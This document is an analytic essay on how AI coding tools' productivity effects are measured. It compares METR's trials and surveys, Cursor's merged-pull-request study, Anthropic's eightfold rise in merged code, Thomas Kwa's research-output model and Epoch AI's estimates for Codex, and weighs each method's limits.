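The gaps between the three figures widen as AI gets better at some tasks and not at others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while value rises by 124%. Transcripts come from the new tasks, so they tend to give the highest figure. The tasks in METR's two trials were probably between old and new, because developers chose them without knowing whether they could use AI.

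The value figure lies between the other two only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. A developer who wrongly believes that AI makes a task faster may choose more such tasks and produce less than before.

Survey answers often mix time saved with work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company's engineers, found that a quarter of the descriptions of useful work with agents concerned tasks that people would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else. One engineer described a problem that would have taken weeks by hand, "so we would never have picked it up". Solving it may have been worthwhile, but it didn't save the engineer weeks, because nobody would have spent weeks on it. The hours in this survey also leave out the time engineers spend on AI-generated material from their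 colleagues.

In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, the median answer was 3x for speed, and the medians for questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. For one of the value questions, the median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to the speedup that participants in the first trial believed they had at about that time (a 20% cut in time, or 1.25 times as fast), but they were in fact slower. The survey respondents were different people answering about value, so they may still have been right, but the rising figures could partly reflect rising enthusiasm.

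METR found other reasons to be cautious about these self-reported gains. It looked closely at seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value of their staff's work, because managers may see more clearly which results mattered.

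Some drawbacks of using a coding agent appear only after the task is finished. In the experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used an agent got more of an initial task right than those who didn't, but understood their own code less well when questioned about it. Both groups then had to extend the code without an agent. Among people who had done equally well on the first task, the agent users did worse on the second. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because an agent can help a weaker programmer match a stronger one's initial score. Still, a trial that measures time only until the first task is done would miss any time developers later lose because they don't understand their code.

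A company can also measure the result that individual tasks are meant to produce, which for an AI developer is better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

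This approach doesn't require anyone to estimate how much time they saved, and it counts optional extra work only if that work leads to better models. But nobody can randomly assign a company to work without AI, so METR had to judge what caused the change in pace from internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

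## Merged code as a measure of productivity at Cursor's customers and Anthropic

METR's October assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and relied on confidential data. Most companies have only their own records, so they count merged pull requests or lines of code and check whether the number rises once developers have an agent. In two prominent results, merged pull requests rose 39% at companies that use Cursor, and merged code rose eightfold at Anthropic. Neither figure depends on guesses about time saved. But a company can merge more code without getting more useful software, and its output can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent.

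### When Cursor made its agent the default

In 2025 Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened after Cursor made the agent the default mode of its editor. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, by Schulz, summarises the results on Cursor's website. Sarkar compared organisations that had used Cursor since before the agent's release with organisations that didn't use Cursor during the study. The first group's rate of merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to the trend in the second group.

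As in the study of customer support workers, the comparison group makes it possible to remove changes that affect everyone, such as a holiday season. Suppose companies with Cursor go from 100 merged pull requests a week to 125, while companies without it go from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is then

1.25 / 0.90 − 1 = 39%

LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports both the 39% effect and a rise of "more than a quarter" in weekly merges among adopters. The two figures may come from different calculations, but they would also be consistent if the comparison group's output fell by about a tenth. In that case, more than a third of the measured effect would come from that fall.

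The full study drew on tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organisations, but LeadDev reports that the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations that used Cursor with only eight that didn't. If one of those eight lays off staff and merges half as much as before, the group's average falls by about 6%, which makes Cursor's agent appear to have raised output by nearly 7%. If the agent had no effect, the comparison group would have had to fall 28% behind for other reasons to produce the whole 39%. That seems unlikely, so the agent probably did raise output, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

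The companies also chose whether to use Cursor. Those that adopt new tools early may be growing faster, and a company that hires more developers merges more pull requests. AI models improved during 2025, and Cursor changed other parts of its product, so the 39% may include gains that the editor's users would have had without the new default. The 39% could also be too low, because companies without Cursor may have used a competing agent. Cursor could have isolated the effect by making the agent the default for a random half of its customers first.

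### What the extra pull requests contained

Developers can easily merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones. Sarkar checked for this and found no significant change in the average number of lines edited or files touched per merged pull request, so splitting is unlikely to explain the 39% increase.

The same check might fail today. Cursor reports that the median size of its users' pull requests more than doubled during 2026, while the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled. A company that counted only pull requests over that period would miss much of the growth in code.

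The share of pull requests that companies reverted did not change significantly in Sarkar's study, but a constant share of a larger total still means more reverts. At a revert rate of 2%, for example, a company that increased its merged pull requests from 1,000 to 1,390 would have about 28 reverts instead of 20. LeadDev describes the measure as covering short-run reverts, so it would miss a fault that surfaced months later.

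The share of pull requests that fixed bugs fell slightly, which could mean that the code improved but could also mean that other kinds of work grew faster. Suppose 250 of a company's 1,000 pull requests fixed bugs before the change, and 320 of 1,390 did afterwards. The share would fall from 25% to 23%, even though the number of bug fixes rose by 28%. An agent that mainly helps people build new features would lower the share even if its code had as many faults as theirs.

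*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) also compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with others over time. Development sped up a lot at first, but the gain faded, while the code remained more complex and continued to trigger more warnings from automatic code checkers. This is consistent with Sarkar's result on reverts, because developers rarely revert a change for making the code harder to work with, and they may not notice the problem until they edit the same code again.

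A larger study, by Microsoft researchers, found a smaller gain. According to the vendor Larridin, the researchers followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers as they got access to Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent in early 2026, and measured a 24% rise in merged pull requests. The researchers warned that merged pull requests measure output, not the value delivered.

### Why experienced developers accept more

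Sarkar also found that junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, Cursor's completion tool, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. For each standard deviation of additional experience, the rate of agent acceptances was about 6% higher relative to the average. If the average rate were 50%, developers with one standard deviation more experience would have a rate of 53%.

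Schulz had expected the opposite and suggests several explanations. Experienced developers may give the agent better instructions and context, or tasks with clearer boundaries, which it can finish in fewer attempts. They may also be more confident that they can judge its code, and so more willing to apply it.

If senior developers accept more of the agent's code because they instruct it well and get better code, training juniors to do the same should help them. If seniors accept more only because they feel surer of their judgement, the higher acceptance rate isn't evidence that the code is better. That confidence could be misplaced, since participants in METR's first trial knew their projects very well and still misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

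In a sample of 1,000 users, about 61% of the requests that opened a conversation asked the agent to write code, and most of the rest asked it to explain something or plan an action. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan before any code, which supports the idea that skill plays a part. Planning first probably helps, but the study didn't test whether it caused the higher acceptance.

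Sarkar and Cursor later studied 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that the average number of weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about complex work rose by 68%, mostly in the last six weeks, and those about simple work by 22%. The mix of requests is more informative than the number of messages, which is ambiguous on its own. Requests about documentation rose by 62% and those about code review by 51%, compared with 15% for user interface design. Developers who produce more code apparently also need more help to understand and check it.

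### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a much larger figure. In the second quarter of that year, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as before they had coding agents. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

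Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write. This makes deliberate padding less likely, though people may still care about a number their employer publishes.

The figure is also an average, which a few people can raise a lot. If nine out of ten engineers wrote as much as before and the tenth wrote 71 times as much, the average would rise eightfold. The denominator counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it changes whenever people in other jobs start or stop coding.

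Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude produced in April 2026, which made one class of errors in the company's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful but, like the optional pull requests of METR's staff, probably not worth the time they would have taken by hand.

### Kwa's estimate of research output

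In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how eight times as much code might affect the amount of research Anthropic's staff produce. The assumptions and the conclusion are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

The model divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In its simplest version, known to economists as a Cobb–Douglas function,

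research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of working time that went into code before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. A researcher with eight times as much code would therefore produce about 2.83 times as much research, because the other half of the job has not grown.

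Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and calls it quite uncertain. The result depends heavily on this choice. U would be exactly 2 if staff used to spend a third of their time on code, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range with records of how its staff spent their time before 2025.

The model also assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

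### Why substitution hardly changes the result

Code can sometimes replace other work. For example, a researcher may run every version of an experiment instead of thinking about which one is best. At other times, more code is of little use until somebody has understood the last set of results. The simple formula assumes a fixed, moderate degree of replacement, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. The higher σ is, the more easily code can replace other work.

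The table applies three of Kwa's results to a ten-hour day that used to have five hours of coding and five of other work.

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed | Hours of coding now | Hours of other work now | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23.3× | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.75× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8× | 5 | 5 | 2.83× |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 8.3 | 1.7 | 2.91× |

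In all three cases, the researcher produces eight times as much code. In the first case, extra code has limited value, so the researcher moves most of their time to other work. They can still produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees several hours a day. In the last case, extra code is valuable, so the researcher spends nearly the whole day coding. Coding must then have sped up much less, or output would have risen far more than eightfold. The total gain differs little between the cases because larger speedups go with less valuable extra code.

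The close agreement is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. But even if output had risen only 2.5 times, the same calculation would give results between about 1.5 and 1.7, so σ would still matter less than β.

Kwa's main calculation treats all code as equally important. AI probably speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run. Kwa therefore tried a version in which the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on routine code. If people used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines would mean that they now write routine code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Much of the growth would then be in routine lines, which add less to the research, and U would be 2.49. For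 other plausible mixes, U ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

### Long code, marginal code and misspent time

All these estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did in 2024. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa calculates that their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI (a 95% confidence interval). Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code, measured in 2024 lines. The version with routine and high-stakes code then gives a U between 1.84 and 2.08.

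Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, even though newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. The argument is reasonable, but as Kwa points out, people who produce more code have less time to read it, and unread code can grow without anybody trimming it.

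Some of the new code also does things that hardly matter. At METR, people have had agents redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa argues that such work must still have some value. If an agent produces in one hour what would have taken 25 hours by hand, and a sensible person considers that hour well spent, the result is worth at least an hour of normal work, or 4% of the value of 25 hours of normal coding.

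That argument, like the rest of the model, depends on people spending their time sensibly. The model infers the value of extra code from researchers' choice to write it. If someone builds tools with an agent because it is fun or feels productive, the model still counts the extra code as valuable.

Kwa considers all three problems plausible but thinks they would have to be very large to bring the true figure below 2, and estimates it at about 2.5. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on a draft, gives them more weight. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after adjusting for length has almost no value, the eightfold rise corresponds to about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the simple formula gives a U of 1.6. Rush also questions whom the average covers and thinks no single metric can settle the question at this stage.

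The objection about the average matters more when the gains are more uneven. In the example above, where one engineer writes 71 times as much and nine write the same as before, applying the formula to each person gives an average U of only 1.74. If half the staff wrote 3 times as much and the other half 13 times, the average would be 2.67, close to the original 2.83. Anthropic could settle this question by publishing the distribution of gains across its engineers.

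Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is possible, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1.6, and a different value of β could move either figure considerably.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the work behind each change

One way to avoid counting padded lines is to estimate how much work each change represents. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. For each of 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026, it had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write the change without AI. It instructed the models to give low estimates for mechanical changes, however many lines they contained. Epoch AI then took the median of the three estimates and totaled the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors.

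| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day by hand, but a few such days would appear in the last column even without AI, so the column is not direct evidence of help from AI. Epoch AI divides the hours among the days on which it finds commits. A developer may work on a change for a week and save it all to the project's history on the last day, and all the hours would then count toward that day.

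The trend is stronger evidence than any single figure. The first quarter's 2.0% comes from only two days, so the second half of 2025, at about 1%, is a better starting point. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the last quarter runs from 6.8% to 9.9%, but it is calculated as if each day were independent, although the same 41 people appear repeatedly. Correcting for repeated sessions from the same user, with an assumed ρ of 0.1, would widen the interval to roughly 5.5% to 11%, but the rise from 1% would still be clear.

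The number of hours is much less certain. For the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were double the true number, a day in the last column would contain only 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can do unaided.

Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, as METR did with its transcripts. It also has no period without AI for comparison, because Codex's developers had AI tools from the start. The results agree with Anthropic's in direction and also show a sharp rise in early 2026, but because of these limits they can't confirm the factor of eight.

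### From lines of code to released software

A company can also measure how much of the extra code becomes finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. It avoided comparisons within the same year because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately.

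The table gives developers' output, relative to using no AI tools, after they adopted code completion, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work on their own.

| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, or a factor of 8.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure. They increased pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A company could truthfully report eight times the output or a fifth more, depending on whether it counted lines of code or releases.

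The number of releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain more improvements than before. The developers also chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so at the start of a busy project. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and they ran the same analysis on non-AI coding tools as a check.

They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide what to release, and an agent that only writes code faster doesn't speed up those steps. Anthropic says human review also became a bottleneck in its own work as the amount of code grew. It now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

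Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, while Kwa infers at least 0.5 from Anthropic's data. At 0.25, Kwa's model could produce an eightfold rise in code only if coding had become about 270 times as fast and staff spent 1.5% of their time on it. That is hard to believe, so if the lower value holds at Anthropic, much of the extra code must be worth very little. However, the two estimates measure slightly different things. Demirer and colleagues model code as passing through successive stages and hold human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas Kwa lets each researcher move time from coding to other work.

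Even released software may go unused. In four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new applications generally grew from mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months did not grow. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones.

### Researchers' output and the pace of progress

Anthropic's statement about its overall progress seems far more modest than the figure of eight times as much code. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace.

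Kwa points out that this is a different quantity from U, which describes how much more the researchers produce. Progress in AI also depends on computing power. A researcher who can prepare three experiments in the time it used to take to prepare one will still have to wait if the company has enough chips to run only one. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

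If researchers produce 2.83 times as much with the same computing power, progress is 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

The eightfold figure covers the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic wrote the system card around the end of the first quarter, when its staff were merging 5.8 times as much code as before. For the first quarter, the two formulas give a U of 2.4 and a pace of 1.6. That pace fits "well short of" a doubling better than 1.77 does.

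In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. By Greenblatt's formula, that would have sped up progress by a factor of 2.1, which is more than Anthropic believed. The company expects the true gain in output was somewhat lower than staff reported.

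Computing power also grows without coding agents. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by the same formula would make progress about 1.6 times as fast each year even if researchers produced no more than before. A company that compares its pace with last year's therefore has to subtract the effect of this growth before it attributes the rest to AI. METR's October assessment gives central estimates of a doubled pace and 80% of the increase due to AI, which would correspond to a pace of 1.8 from AI alone. That is very close to Kwa's 1.77, but METR's range for the total is wide enough to fit Rush's more sceptical assumptions too.
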